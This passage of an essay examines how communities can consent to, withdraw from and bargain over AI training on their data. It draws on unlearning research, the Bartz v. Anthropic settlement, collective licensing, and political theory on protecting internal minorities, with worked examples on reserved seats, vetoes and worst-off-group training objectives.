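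Most unlearning research on large language models therefore tries to adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data, with poor results so far. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), retrained "unlearned" models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost. The models then recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other facts from the same set. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that some methods left 21% of the unwanted knowledge in place. When they compressed the models to four bits per parameter, a common way of saving memory, the figure rose to 83%, which means much of the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed.

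Leaving material out from the start works better than trying to remove it after training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data. The resulting models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject. By analogy, this supports withholding material, but a community can achieve the same effect only if nobody else holds similar material.

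Proposals from 2026 still rely on good records. Mushkani's ledger can mark consent as withdrawn so that a developer knows what to omit from future training, but this does not alter an existing model. A regulator can go further and order a company to delete the whole model, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo app company that had built facial recognition models from its users' pictures. A company will resist such an order much harder if the model cost hundreds of millions of dollars and one village's recordings were a tiny part of its training data.

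### Separate datasets, separate components and short licences

The simplest way for a community to make later withdrawal easier is to store the minority-dialect recordings as a separate dataset with its own terms. If those speakers change their minds, the developer can leave the dataset out of the next version of the model, but the current version stays as it is.

Dissenting members have more control when their data is used to train a separate model component. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), Weijia Shi and colleagues let each data owner train a module alongside a shared public model, then joined the modules. Removing a module removes its dataset's influence without retraining, provided that no other part of the model learned from the same data. This suits a dialect group that wants to withdraw together, but if only one speaker objects, somebody still has to retrain the dialect module without that speaker's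 data.

Time-limited licences require nothing of dissenters until they expire, and then give them another chance to persuade the rest. If expiry ends only the company's right to use the recordings, the company can keep running the model it has already trained. The contract should therefore also require the company to retire the model, or at least remove the relevant component. Even this fails if the company has published the model for anyone to download.

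A separate component under a two-year licence would give the minority-dialect speakers the most protection. It would also be the most expensive arrangement for the company, which might offer a lower fee.

### How *Bartz v. Anthropic* bound a class of authors

In 2024, the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for downloading their books from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, two collections of pirated books. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026), Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on copyrighted books was fair use, which US law allows without the owner's permission, but that downloading and keeping pirated copies was not. The parties settled that August for $1.5 billion. The settlement concerned the pirated copies and does not establish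 that training needs consent.

Press reports have blurred this distinction. Anthropic told the court that neither collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially, but ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) describes the money as payment for using pirated copies to train Claude.

The case was a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) defines the class as the owners of reproduction rights in 482,460 listed books. Each book needed a standard identification number and registration with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Some authors were therefore excluded because their publisher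 hadn't registered their books in time. One complained in a post quoted by Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) that a publisher had failed to register three of their books and would still take half the money for two others.

The class never voted. The court appointed the three writers, two of them through their companies, as representatives, and chose two law firms to act for the whole class. The representatives gave evidence, helped negotiate the settlement and edited the notices to members. Nobody objected to their appointment. Each received $15,000, less than a third of what the lawyers had requested for them.

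The settlement administrator sent notices to 594,945 potential members and reached owners of 99.5% of the books. Members had until 9 February 2026 to object or opt out and until 30 March to file a claim. By mid-April they had filed claims for 91.3% of the books, while 350 valid opt-outs covered 1,802 books, or about 0.4%. Nobody had filed a claim or opted out for roughly 40,000 books, but their owners still lost the right to sue over the conduct the settlement covered.

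The high claim rate is weak evidence that authors liked the settlement, because a publisher could file the claim, and an author who disapproved still had good reason to take the money. The rate is unusually high, however, compared with the estimates Writer Beware cites, which put average participation in class actions below 10%.

The court received 54 objections and comments. Seven objectors spoke at a hearing in May, most of them for two minutes, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Final approval of class settlement hearing in Bartz v. Anthropic recap* (2026). Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, rejected every objection and approved the settlement on 20 July 2026.

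| Objection | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| The list omits eligible books | Owners of unlisted books are outside the class and keep their claims |
| Registration should not matter | Registration gave all members the same evidence and a route to fixed damages |
| About $3,000 a book is too little | The usual award is $750, and a trial could have brought nothing |
| Anthropic should delete its models or credit its sources | This went beyond the settlement and the remedies available through it |
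| The case should go to trial | Some members' greater appetite for risk does not prevent approval |
| The official who settles disputes will favour publishers | The court had checked the official's credentials and conflicts of interest |

Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) observes that the most substantial objections came from people outside the class, who remain free to sue. But many of them would gain little by suing, because US law generally denies statutory damages to owners who had not registered their works before the infringement.

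Opting out did more for those who could afford it. About 100 authors and publishers who had left the class sued Anthropic separately. They include the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, who opted out late. She had suffered a stroke and said she could not understand the notice, which she had not received in Spanish. The judge accepted her request and that of her nephew and co-author, who had missed the deadline by a week, but refused the other late requests, including one from an entertainment lawyer to whom the administrator had sent three notices.

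Neither leaving nor objecting has changed a model so far. Under its copyright settlement, Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, subject to legal duties to preserve evidence, but can keep its models. Members gave up only claims about copying before 25 August 2025. They can still sue over what the models produce and over anything Anthropic does after that date.

*The Negotiation Class* applies Hirschman's terms to class actions, where opting out is exit, objecting is voice and going along is loyalty. Legal scholars disagree about which to strengthen. Coffee (2000), in *Class Action Accountability*, argues that better exit rights control class lawyers more effectively than attempts to improve voice. Litwak (2026) proposes that courts consider how much members participated when judging whether their lawyers represented them adequately. An objector who gets two minutes at a hearing, after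 the lawyers have negotiated the terms, has very little voice. Litwak's proposal seems more useful for AI training, because the model still affects members who leave.

### When two people claim the same book

The settlement pays a fixed amount per book, so an author and a publisher who both claim the same book must divide the payment. For trade and academic books, the default is an equal split if the publishing contract is still in force. If the rights have returned to the author, the author gets the full amount. Educational books have no default, and the split depends on the contract.

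The administrator shows each claimant what the others have asked for. If they disagree, they have 60 days to submit evidence, and they can keep negotiating after that. A court-appointed special master, Theodore Cheng, decides any remaining dispute, and nobody can appeal his decision. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, disputed books miss the first round of payments and the money for them stays in reserve. This prevents one dispute from delaying everyone else, but it puts pressure on whichever claimant needs the money sooner.

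Textbook authors, who make up about a quarter of the class, have complained most. *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (Albanese, 2026) reports on a letter in which their association says many publishers are claiming 85% to 95% of the payment. Writer Beware estimates the payment at $3,127 per book after costs, which would leave the author between $156 and $469. An author who fought to raise a 10% share to 50% would gain about $1,250, which would cover just over two hours of a lawyer's time at $550 an hour, the lowest rate the class lawyers charged. A publisher with thousands of titles can use the same lawyer and argument for all of them, so it can afford to use the procedure fully and an author can't, even though the rules are the same for both.

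### Licensing the work of people who never joined

*Bartz* settled claims about past conduct, and extended collective licensing would apply a similar default to future uses. A society that represents many authors agrees a licence with a user, and the law extends it to authors who never joined, unless they opt out. Nordic countries have used the method since the 1960s, for example in broadcasting. Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows it where individual permission is impractical. The society must be sufficiently representative, treat non-members equally, publicise the scheme and let authors opt out easily at any time.

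Spain tried to apply extended collective licensing to AI. On 19 November 2024, its culture ministry published a draft decree under which societies could license works for training general-purpose models without each owner's permission. Wolters Kluwer's *A first look at the Spanish proposal to introduce ECL* called it the first of its kind. Organisations of writers, artists and audiovisual workers objected, some under the slogan "Not like this". The minister suspended the decree on 29 January 2025 to begin talks with them (Bustamante, 2025, *Interruption of adoption of draft royal decree*), and the government then withdrew it.

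The writers objected largely to the default. The European Writers' Council's *SPAIN* (2025) cites a survey in which half of authors did not want to license their work for AI. If only 0.4% of works had left the Spanish scheme, as in *Bartz*, societies would have licensed the work of nearly everyone in that unwilling half. The comparison is rough, because authors in *Bartz* were paid to stay and gave up no future rights. Still, it suggests that a low opt-out rate is a poor measure of how many people agree.

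Opting out online is also difficult. Creative Commons complains in *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission, that there is no agreed technical standard and that developers ignore existing signals. It proposes an EU register of opt-outs.

The law around these schemes is still changing. In March 2026, the European Parliament called for new rules to protect creative work from AI training. On 3 November, in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) treated the questions about training as hypothetical but examined them anyway. Szpunar finds that training involves copying, and that applying the EU's text and data mining exception to it would not unreasonably harm rightsholders. The opinion does not bind the EU's Court of Justice. If the court agreed, a developer would need a licence mainly for works whose owners had reserved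 their rights, and those owners are the least likely to want a society to license for them.

A week later, Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposed a collective payment scheme instead, arguing that individual deals reach only the largest developers and rightsholders. Payment would help a novelist who wants a share of the proceeds, but would not by itself help one who wants the novel left out. Australia is considering an opt-out system, which all 23 members of the British Creators' Rights Alliance opposed in October (*Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government*, 2026).

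### Reopening a decision

Dissenters who can neither win nor usefully leave may want the community to decide again. Giving a decision an expiry date is the simplest way to arrange this. If a licence lapses after two years unless members renew it, the work of winning another vote falls on its supporters instead of its opponents.

Some events should reopen the question sooner, for example if the company wants to add voice cloning, sell the model or use it in police work, or if it fails a dialect test it had promised to pass. The release in *Bartz* has a similar effect. It covers only past copying, so Anthropic would need new permission, or a legal defence, for a new use. A court rejected the proposed Google Books settlement in 2011 partly because it gave away future claims. Consent assemblies would also meet again when the technology or the law changed.

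Members also need a way to force a vote when no such event has occurred. Dissenters would do this by collecting signatures, so the threshold determines which groups can succeed. If 10% of the 13,000 members must sign, the 1,000 minority-dialect speakers cannot reopen the licence without help, even if they all sign. At 5%, they need 650 signatures, or about two thirds of their group. A rule against repeating a failed petition within a year, unless something has changed, would keep the losing side from wearing everyone else down.

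The contract determines which versions of the model a fresh decision affects. If the decision applies only to future versions, the company can plan ahead and will probably pay more, but the present model stays in use. If it can also end the use of the present model, dissenters have much more to gain, but the company has a reason to offer less.

These rights do little for members who are afraid to use them. The dwarfism organisation described earlier put some members on probation after a political dispute. An organisation can protect critics by having an outsider check petition signatures in confidence, and by forbidding anyone to withdraw services from people who sign. It should send complaints about abusive conduct to people who had no part in the disputed decision. Mushkani warns that detailed records of participation could help someone punish dissent, and suggests using pseudonyms. American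 courts sometimes award class representatives extra money for risking retaliation. In one case against technology employers, representatives who had taken that risk at work received $80,000 or $120,000 each.

### Opt-outs and bargaining power

The main objection to generous exit rights is that they destroy the community's bargaining power. A company will pay more for a complete archive than for one from which members can withdraw their material. The members with the most valuable material also have the most reason to leave. Suppose four families hold recordings worth 100, 60, 30 and 10 to a company and agree to share the income equally, at 50 each. The first two would earn more alone, so they leave. The other two would now get 20 each, so the third leaves as well, and the fourth has to negotiate alone. The company can speed up these departures by making private offers.

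Supporters of exit reply that negotiators work harder when members can leave. Coffee (2008), in *Accountability and Competition in Securities Class Actions*, argues that encouraging opt-outs makes class lawyers compete and serve their clients more faithfully. Williams (2016) adds that some members object to the purpose others use their claims for, and a better price would not satisfy them. In *Bartz*, the opt-outs did not prevent a $1.5 billion settlement. A language community might lose more members, though, because they could leave to sell recordings privately, which is much cheaper than suing.

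The objection applies strongly to members who leave to sell separately, but much less to those who want their material left out altogether. In the example, no family leaves if leaving means earning nothing. A community can therefore let anyone withhold their recordings while asking members to agree in advance not to license withheld recordings to the same company for, say, two years. American labour law has a comparable rule. The Supreme Court held in *J. I. Case Co. v. NLRB* (1944) that an employer cannot use individual contracts to avoid bargaining with its workers' chosen union. Independent authors would have to check competition law before making such a pact, and it would not bind speakers who never joined the organisation.

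## Protecting vulnerable subgroups

The language organisation can get better terms by bargaining for all 13,000 members at once than any of them could get alone. But this also gives its leaders more power over the 1,000 minority-dialect speakers, who might otherwise have made their own deal or refused to make one. These speakers are an internal minority, a weaker subgroup within a community that may itself be a minority in society.

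The philosopher Leslie Green wrote about the rights of internal minorities in a 1994 essay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) lists women, children, sexual minorities and religious dissenters among the people at risk. It adds that leaders may exaggerate their group's unity to strengthen its case with outsiders. Even a well-meaning negotiator has a reason to keep disagreement quiet, because telling a company that every speaker insists on a ban on voice cloning gives more leverage than admitting that some speakers don't mind.

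Philosophers developed most of the theory by thinking about states that give legal powers to cultural and religious minorities, so it applies to AI training by analogy. The evidence on training methods and on what models write is directly about AI.

### Protection against outsiders and power over members

The philosopher Will Kymlicka argues in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) that people need a secure culture to make meaningful choices about their lives. He argues that people born into a minority culture did not choose the disadvantage that comes with it, so they can claim special rights to offset it. He defends rights that a group holds against outsiders, which he calls external protections, but rejects rights that a group holds against its own members, which he calls internal restrictions.

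An organisation that stops a company from copying its archive uses an external protection. If it forbids a speaker to publish her own stories, or suspends members who criticise a licence, it imposes an internal restriction. Some rules do both. A rule that companies may deal only with the organisation stops them from buying recordings one speaker at a time, but it also stops minority-dialect speakers from commissioning a dialect model that the board has no interest in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the two as sometimes "different sides of the same coin", since tribal self-government can include the power to make membership rules like the one Julia Martinez challenged.

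Kymlicka's distinction is still useful for narrowing such a rule. The organisation could claim exclusive control over the shared archive and leave dialect speakers free to make new recordings with anyone they like. It would lose bargaining power only over material it never held.

Susan Moller Okin, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (2001), doubted that group rights and women's equality are easily reconciled. Religious groups often most want control of marriage and divorce, where women have the most to lose. Okin describes the case of Shah Bano, an Indian Muslim woman whose husband, a successful lawyer, divorced her after 40 years and left her without an income. The Supreme Court ordered him to support her under a general law against leaving people destitute. Many Muslims protested that a Hindu-majority state was interpreting their religious law, and during the protests Shah Bano herself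 publicly renounced the judgment. In 1986 parliament passed an act to reverse it.

Okin concluded that a group seeking official recognition should first bring its rules into line with basic equality, and that outsiders should make sure the group's women have been heard, not just "the elders or the men". The Indian case is less one-sided than her account suggests, since a month before her talk the Supreme Court had interpreted the 1986 act as requiring husbands to make fair provision for a divorced wife's future. But Shah Bano's renunciation supports Okin's concern, because a woman who wins in court may still be unable to resist pressure at home.

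Kymlicka replied that multiculturalism and feminism are allies, since both reject the idea that equality always means identical treatment. He could add that his theory never defended the restrictions Okin attacks. The remaining disagreement is largely about a factual question, whether the groups that ask for powers would use them against women. If they would, a liberal has to refuse the powers or attach conditions, such as a bill of rights. A developer faces the same choice when it recognises one organisation as the only seller of a language's recordings.

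### Whether a right to leave is enough

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would attach no such conditions. In his view only individuals have rights, and the most important one here is the freedom to form associations and leave them. He thinks the state should neither grant groups special powers nor reform their customs. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, a review of Kukathas's book *The Liberal Archipelago*, explains that the book's title pictures associations as islands in the sea of society. The society is liberal because people can move between islands, even if life on some of them is illiberal. Most liberals think freedom to leave is necessary, but Norton notes that Kukathas is unusual in thinking it sufficient.

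Kukathas's position has an advantage over Okin's because no official has to decide which customs are oppressive. He accepts its drawbacks, which include tolerating communities that leave children unable to read or deny them conventional medical care.

Okin argues that people who cannot leave have less say while they stay. If a husband can end a marriage easily and his wife cannot, he has more power over every decision they make together. In the language community, city speakers who use the national language at work can ignore a bad speech model, but an elderly villager who speaks only the minority dialect cannot. The board therefore has more reason to worry about losing the city speakers. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, similarly argue that people are not free to leave unless they have the means to go, even if nobody would stop them.

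Kukathas (2013), in *Exit, freedom and gender*, recognises that what a right to leave means in practice depends on the group, the society outside it and the status of the person leaving. But his theory requires that people who leave have somewhere else to go, and a dialect speaker who resigns from the organisation will still encounter its speech model at the hospital.

### Dividing authority

*The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies* (2000), by the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar, describes the paradox of multicultural vulnerability, in which a well-meant policy that helps a minority can place heavy burdens on particular members of it. Shachar tries to avoid making people choose between their culture and their rights.

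Shachar's *Transformative accommodation*, a chapter of a 2001 book, proposes splitting authority over a group's members between the group and the state. In a divorce, for example, a religious authority might decide whether the marriage has ended while a civil court divides the property. If one authority fails people, they can turn to the other at set points. Each authority has a reason to treat them better because it could lose them.

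For an AI licence, the organisation might decide which recordings leave the archive, while a regulator or independent ombudsman rules on complaints about the use of a person's voice. If the organisation ignored a speaker's complaint for 60 days, the speaker could take it to the regulator or ombudsman without resigning from the organisation.

Kukathas would object that this gives the state a foothold in the community. Shachar's supporters can answer that the state already has one, since its courts would enforce the contract the board signs. *Individual Vulnerability and Cultural Transformation*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, raises a more practical objection, that Shachar overestimates how well the design would work. The people under most pressure may be the least able to use a second authority, as Shah Bano's experience suggests.

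A minority's institutions can also influence the state's. *Transforming Transformative Accommodation* examines maintenance claims by Palestinian Muslim wives in Israel, which both sharia courts and civil family courts hear. It argues that contact between the two systems changes both. An ombudsman who hears many cases from one language community might similarly learn from its customs, or start to accept the board's version of them.

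Shachar's approach still fits AI training better than relying on exit, because people can leave an organisation but often cannot avoid its model. It also requires less of a community than Okin's demand that it reform in advance. How much it protects people depends on the safeguards.

### Reserved seats

A random panel can easily leave out a small subgroup. Kyi and colleagues note that citizens' councils, the smaller counterparts of citizens' assemblies, often have just 15 members. In the invented community, 1 in 13 members is a minority-dialect speaker, so a purely random council of 15 has about a (12/13)<sup>15</sup>, or 30%, chance of including none of them and a 38% chance of including exactly one. A random assembly of 100 would almost never leave them out entirely, but would include only seven or eight on average.

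Choosing members to match the population would guarantee a subgroup of 1,000 dialect speakers one seat out of 15. That member would have to explain the dialect, represent the whole subgroup and disagree with 14 colleagues. An organisation that wants the subgroup to have more influence has to reserve more seats for it than its share of the population would provide.

Reserved positions can change decisions. Since the 1990s, India has reserved a third of village council leadership positions for women, choosing the villages at random. Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo compared 265 councils in *Women as Policy Makers* (2004) and found that female leaders invested more in what women in their villages had asked for, such as drinking water. But these women ran their councils, which gave them much more power than someone with one seat among 15.

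Reserving three of the council's 15 seats for speakers of the minority dialect would ensure that the council heard their objections, but the other 12 members could still outvote them, even under a 75% threshold, which requires 12 votes. If four of the 15 seats were reserved, at least one of those four members would have to agree for a proposal to reach the threshold.

The subgroup also needs to choose its own representatives. If all 13,000 members vote, the 12,000 who don't speak the dialect can choose whichever dialect speakers are most agreeable to them. A separate vote is harder to hold when membership of the subgroup is private. A disability organisation, for example, cannot easily hold a vote among its gay members without asking people to disclose that they are gay.

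### Separate deliberation

People may say little in front of those they depend on. A separate meeting lets a subgroup work out what it wants before it faces the rest of the community. Some feminist theorists, including Seyla Benhabib and Monique Deveaux, favour settling disputes over cultural practices through discussion that gives special weight to the women most affected, rather than through the judgment of liberal outsiders.

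Kyi and colleagues protect vulnerable subgroups in both of their invented examples of consent assemblies. In one, websites want data to improve their design, and people who use accessibility features have their own assembly. In the other, a start-up wants to train an image generator on photographs people have uploaded, and the data protection authority adds a panel of women and racialised people because AI systems have harmed these groups before.

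The proposal has no rule for what happens if the panels disagree. The photograph example doesn't need one, because the general assembly refuses anyway. If the general assembly had agreed and the separate panel had refused, the start-up could have left out pictures of women and racialised people and ended up with a model that drew them badly, or trained on the pictures and overruled the panel. Organisers should therefore decide in advance whether a separate panel gives advice, sets conditions or has a veto.

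A combined panel may also hide differences among its members. For example, a white woman and a Black man may worry about different uses of their photographs. If the panel reports only a joint view, one of them could remain unheard.

### Vetoes

A rule that requires a majority within each subgroup would let the subgroup's decision block the company's original licence and allow only the narrower one.

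A related rule scores each proposal by its support in the least supportive group. The original licence scores 0.10 and the narrower one 0.60. Group-aware consensus multiplies every group's support together, but this score depends only on that one group, so a licence with 60% support in all four groups would score the same as one with 60% in one group and unanimous support in the other three.

Vetoes prevent a majority from imposing burdens that it does not share. Their main drawback is that they let very few people stop everyone else. If a majority of the minority-dialect speakers must agree, 500 of them, less than 4% of all members, can block a licence. If two thirds must agree, 334 can. The subgroup, or whoever leads it, could use this power to demand concessions on unrelated matters. The organisation can reduce the problem by limiting the veto to questions that affect the subgroup differently,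 such as the use of dialect recordings, and excluding those that don't, such as the choice of accountant.

A subgroup's veto can also block what its most vulnerable members want. Suppose a community includes 1,000 minority-dialect speakers who hold a veto as a group. Of the 300 who cannot read, 240 want a tool that reads letters aloud. Only 230 of the other 700 agree, because the rest worry about who will hold the recordings. The subgroup rejects the tool by 530 votes to 470, and its veto stops the tool even if the rest of the community is in favour. Giving the 300 their own veto would not help, since a veto can only prevent things. They would need a positive right, such as the right to run a small trial with recordings from speakers who volunteer.

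### Rights that no vote can remove

Some protections should not depend on winning a vote. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples limits self-government in this way. Article 18 covers the choice of representatives, and Article 44 guarantees equal rights for men and women. Together, they imply that a people's own procedures should not exclude women from deciding who negotiates over their recordings.

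Article 22 calls for particular attention to the rights and special needs of Indigenous elders, women, young people, children and people with disabilities. It also requires states, together with Indigenous peoples, to protect women and children against violence and discrimination. A ministry funding a speech archive would have good reason under this article to consult both the council that signs the contract and elders who cannot type. But the article does not give these groups a veto, and it does not mention minority dialect speakers or sexual minorities.

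A community can write its own list of protections. It might forbid cloning a living person's voice without that person's permission, or releasing recordings of children before they are old enough to decide. A speaker who did not want her voice cloned would then not need to persuade thousands of others to agree.

Such a list of rights fails when a harm occurs that its drafters did not foresee. The organisation might ban voice cloning but not a model that guesses a speaker's village, religion or illness from their accent. Yet each right added to the list gives someone else a way to stop the project. A right also means little without someone to enforce it, as Martinez found.

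### Independent complaints

A complaints officer who does not answer to the board can address harms to people too few to win a vote. For example, a woman might discover that the archive contains an interview in which she describes her husband's violence. The officer could withhold that recording while investigating, without reopening the whole licence.

Having a separate officer handle complaints prevents leaders from judging complaints against themselves, unless they appoint the officer, control the officer's budget or can ignore the findings. Confidentiality is also difficult in a small community, where a report that mentions "a widow from the upper village" may reveal who complained. The officer may therefore have to accept complaints through a trusted third party, and sometimes publish nothing except the change to the dataset.

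### Training for the average or for the worst-off

Developers face a similar choice between the majority and the least satisfied group when they decide what training should optimise. Let m be a possible model, S<sub>g</sub>(m) the average satisfaction of group g with it, and w<sub>g</sub> that group's share of the population. A developer who wants the highest average satisfaction chooses m to maximise

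w<sub>1</sub>S<sub>1</sub>(m) + w<sub>2</sub>S<sub>2</sub>(m) + … + w<sub>k</sub>S<sub>k</sub>(m)

A developer who puts the worst-off group first chooses m to maximise

min{S<sub>1</sub>(m), S<sub>2</sub>(m), …, S<sub>k</sub>(m)}

Suppose the company can build one of three speech recognisers for the community's 10,000 speakers, and satisfaction is the share of words the recogniser gets right.

| Model | Main dialect (9,000 speakers) | Minority dialect (1,000 speakers) | Average | Worst-off group |
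|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 60% |
| B | 92% | 85% | 91.3% | 85% |
| C | 86% | 86% | 86.0% | 86% |

The first formula selects A, which gains 0.2 points on average but gets 40% of minority-dialect words wrong. Bondi and colleagues compare this to a familiar problem in machine learning, where a system trained mostly on one kind of example performs poorly on rare ones. The second formula selects C, which scores six points lower than B for 9,000 people and one point higher for 1,000. Most people would probably prefer B. A developer can select it by requiring at least 80% accuracy for every group and then maximising the average.

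Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues applied the second formula to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). They proved that a single reward model fitted to everyone's rankings cannot represent sharply divided preferences well. Their method groups annotators by how they rank answers, learns a reward model for each group, and trains the main model to raise the lowest group's score. They reported that, compared with ordinary training, this increased how often minority groups preferred the model's answers by more than 33%, with no loss to the majority. The models they tested were small by today's standards.

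This method requires comparing satisfaction across groups, which cannot be done from rankings alone. Rankings show that a group prefers one answer to another, but not how happy it is with either. If a developer adds ten points to every score in one group's reward model, that group's rankings stay the same, but a different group may now appear worst-off. Somebody therefore has to choose a common scale. Word accuracy works for a speech recogniser, but there is no measure so simple for a chatbot's answers about religion. In 2025, Kihyun Kim and colleagues proposed instead that a model should reflect groups of opinion in proportion to their size. That keeps one group from deciding everything, but would give the minority dialect only a tenth of the influence.

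More recent results suggest that developers may not know what small groups want. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on material from 6,919 Reddit communities. Given a description of a community and about four possible replies to a post, the best model picked the community's favorite reply 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers. Predicting how opinion divided within a community was even harder.

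Reddit votes are a rough measure of values, and companies have since replaced several of the models. Still, the pattern is a reason not to use a model's rankings in place of those from minority-dialect speakers when theirs are expensive to collect. Training for the worst-off group requires data from that group.

### Reporting results by subgroup

If the company reports only that model A recognises 91.5% of words, outsiders cannot see that it fails minority-dialect speakers. Publishing both scores takes little effort and gives those speakers evidence for a complaint. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that current evaluation hides such failures because benchmarks average across people and developers often discard examples on which annotators disagree, treating the disagreement as noise. Developers could therefore drop from the training data a statement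 that only dialect speakers find insulting.

Separate scores have to be precise enough to use. If the company tests the minority dialect on 200 single words and gets 85% right, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 80% to 90%. Splitting the results by age and sex would leave too few words in each category to estimate accuracy reliably. Publishing a low score does not oblige anyone to improve it unless the licence sets a minimum score and a penalty for missing it.

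The measure can also miss what matters to the subgroup, as Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*. They took 2,120 Reddit sentences from a collection about anti-autistic language and told ten models to rewrite each sentence twice while keeping its meaning, once as an autistic person talking to other autistic people and once as a non-autistic person talking to other non-autistic people. They excluded three models from the comparison because their output was unusable or too limited. The other seven produced 14,840 pairs of rewrites, of which 13,274 were valid.

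The autistic versions shared fewer words with the originals, but the gap was very small: 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, though consistent across the data. Both versions preserved the meaning about equally well. They were also often similar to each other, averaging 0.66, so most models barely distinguished the two voices.

Reading the output revealed problems that the scores did not. One model often produced only the words "Rewritten Sentence:" when it was supposed to write as an autistic person. Another scored well but invented content based on stereotypes. Others described how they would do the task but never did it.

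Rizvi and colleagues compared how models and two autistic adults judged whether 15 sentences were anti-autistic. One sentence asked whether "autism speak" had been good in the past. Both adults recognised a sincere question about the charity Autism Speaks, but most models interpreted it as a comment on how autistic people talk and classified it as hostile. A model also flagged someone's affectionate story about their mother, who denied that they were autistic. A filter meant to protect autistic people could remove their own accounts from a training set if it relied on such judgements.

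The study is better evidence that these models failed at the task than of why they failed. Rizvi and colleagues blame safety training, but they did not compare the same model before and after it. They acknowledge that some of the odd output may come from an instruction in their prompts to save results to a spreadsheet. Some of the Reddit sentences are hostile remarks about autistic people, so staying close to the original wording does not show that a rewrite sounds authentically autistic. Three other language models analyzed the rewrites, and no autistic readers rated them. The tested models have at most 20 billion parameters, so leading models may do much better. The two annotators also disagreed about three of the 15 sentences.

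A community could still borrow the design by asking a model to write in two of the community's dialects, checking whether the results differ, and paying speakers of each dialect to say whether the text sounds like them.

### Subgroups within subgroups

Every safeguard that names a subgroup has to define it, and the definition can outlast its purpose. Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution, which ended a war in 1995, protects Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs from each other by reserving one seat for each group in a three-member presidency. This excludes everyone else, so Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for election to it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that this was discrimination, but more than a decade later the country had not changed the rule.

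Dialects are less rigid than this, and many families speak more than one. Registering each member under a single dialect may create a division that villagers had not made. Jeremy Waldron warns that efforts to preserve a culture can favour one supposedly pure version of it. A model trained only on "correct" minority-dialect speech might do the same. The organisation could avoid some of the harm by letting people say which dialect they speak at each vote, and by giving reserved seats an expiry date.

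Subgroups also contain weaker subgroups. Women who speak the minority dialect may want different terms from the men, and widows different terms from married women. Giving each of them a veto would block most decisions. If four groups each have an independent 90% chance of approving a licence, all four approve it 66% of the time. Dividing each group by sex and into two age bands makes 16 groups, and they all approve only 19% of the time. This is a good reason to reserve vetoes for one or two subgroups that face a distinct and serious harm. Individual rights and a complaints officer can protect people in smaller categories without anyone having to list the categories.

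### When outside protection becomes control

Outsiders who insist on hearing vulnerable members can end up choosing which members to hear. Okin suggested that younger women should take part in negotiations over group rights, because older women might have accepted the group's hierarchy. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, replied that this resembled "divide and rule". He also argued that liberalism is not foreign to formerly colonised peoples or held only by the young. Other critics say some feminist arguments treat minority women as incapable of making their own choices.

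A company could exploit this too. If the community refused to grant a licence, the company might declare that the descendants were the community's most neglected members, note that 80% of them wanted the licence, and offer to protect their interests by signing with them alone.

Intervention can also backfire. Cécile Laborde argues that France's ban on headscarves in state schools encouraged some parents to move their daughters to religious schools and led Muslims to defend the practice more firmly. Jeff Spinner-Halev adds that a state which has oppressed a people is badly placed to force reforms on it, except to prevent serious physical harm. But leaving a community alone also harms some of its members, usually those with the least power to object.

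A developer's option is more limited than a state's, but it can decline to buy. It can refuse to sign until the minority-dialect speakers have met separately and chosen their own representatives, and it can pay for an interpreter and a complaints officer whom both sides accept. It should not treat the subgroup's approval as permission to ignore the community's refusal. Respecting that refusal would disappoint the 240 people who cannot read and want a tool to read their letters aloud, so the organisation would owe them an explanation and a chance to propose their own trial.
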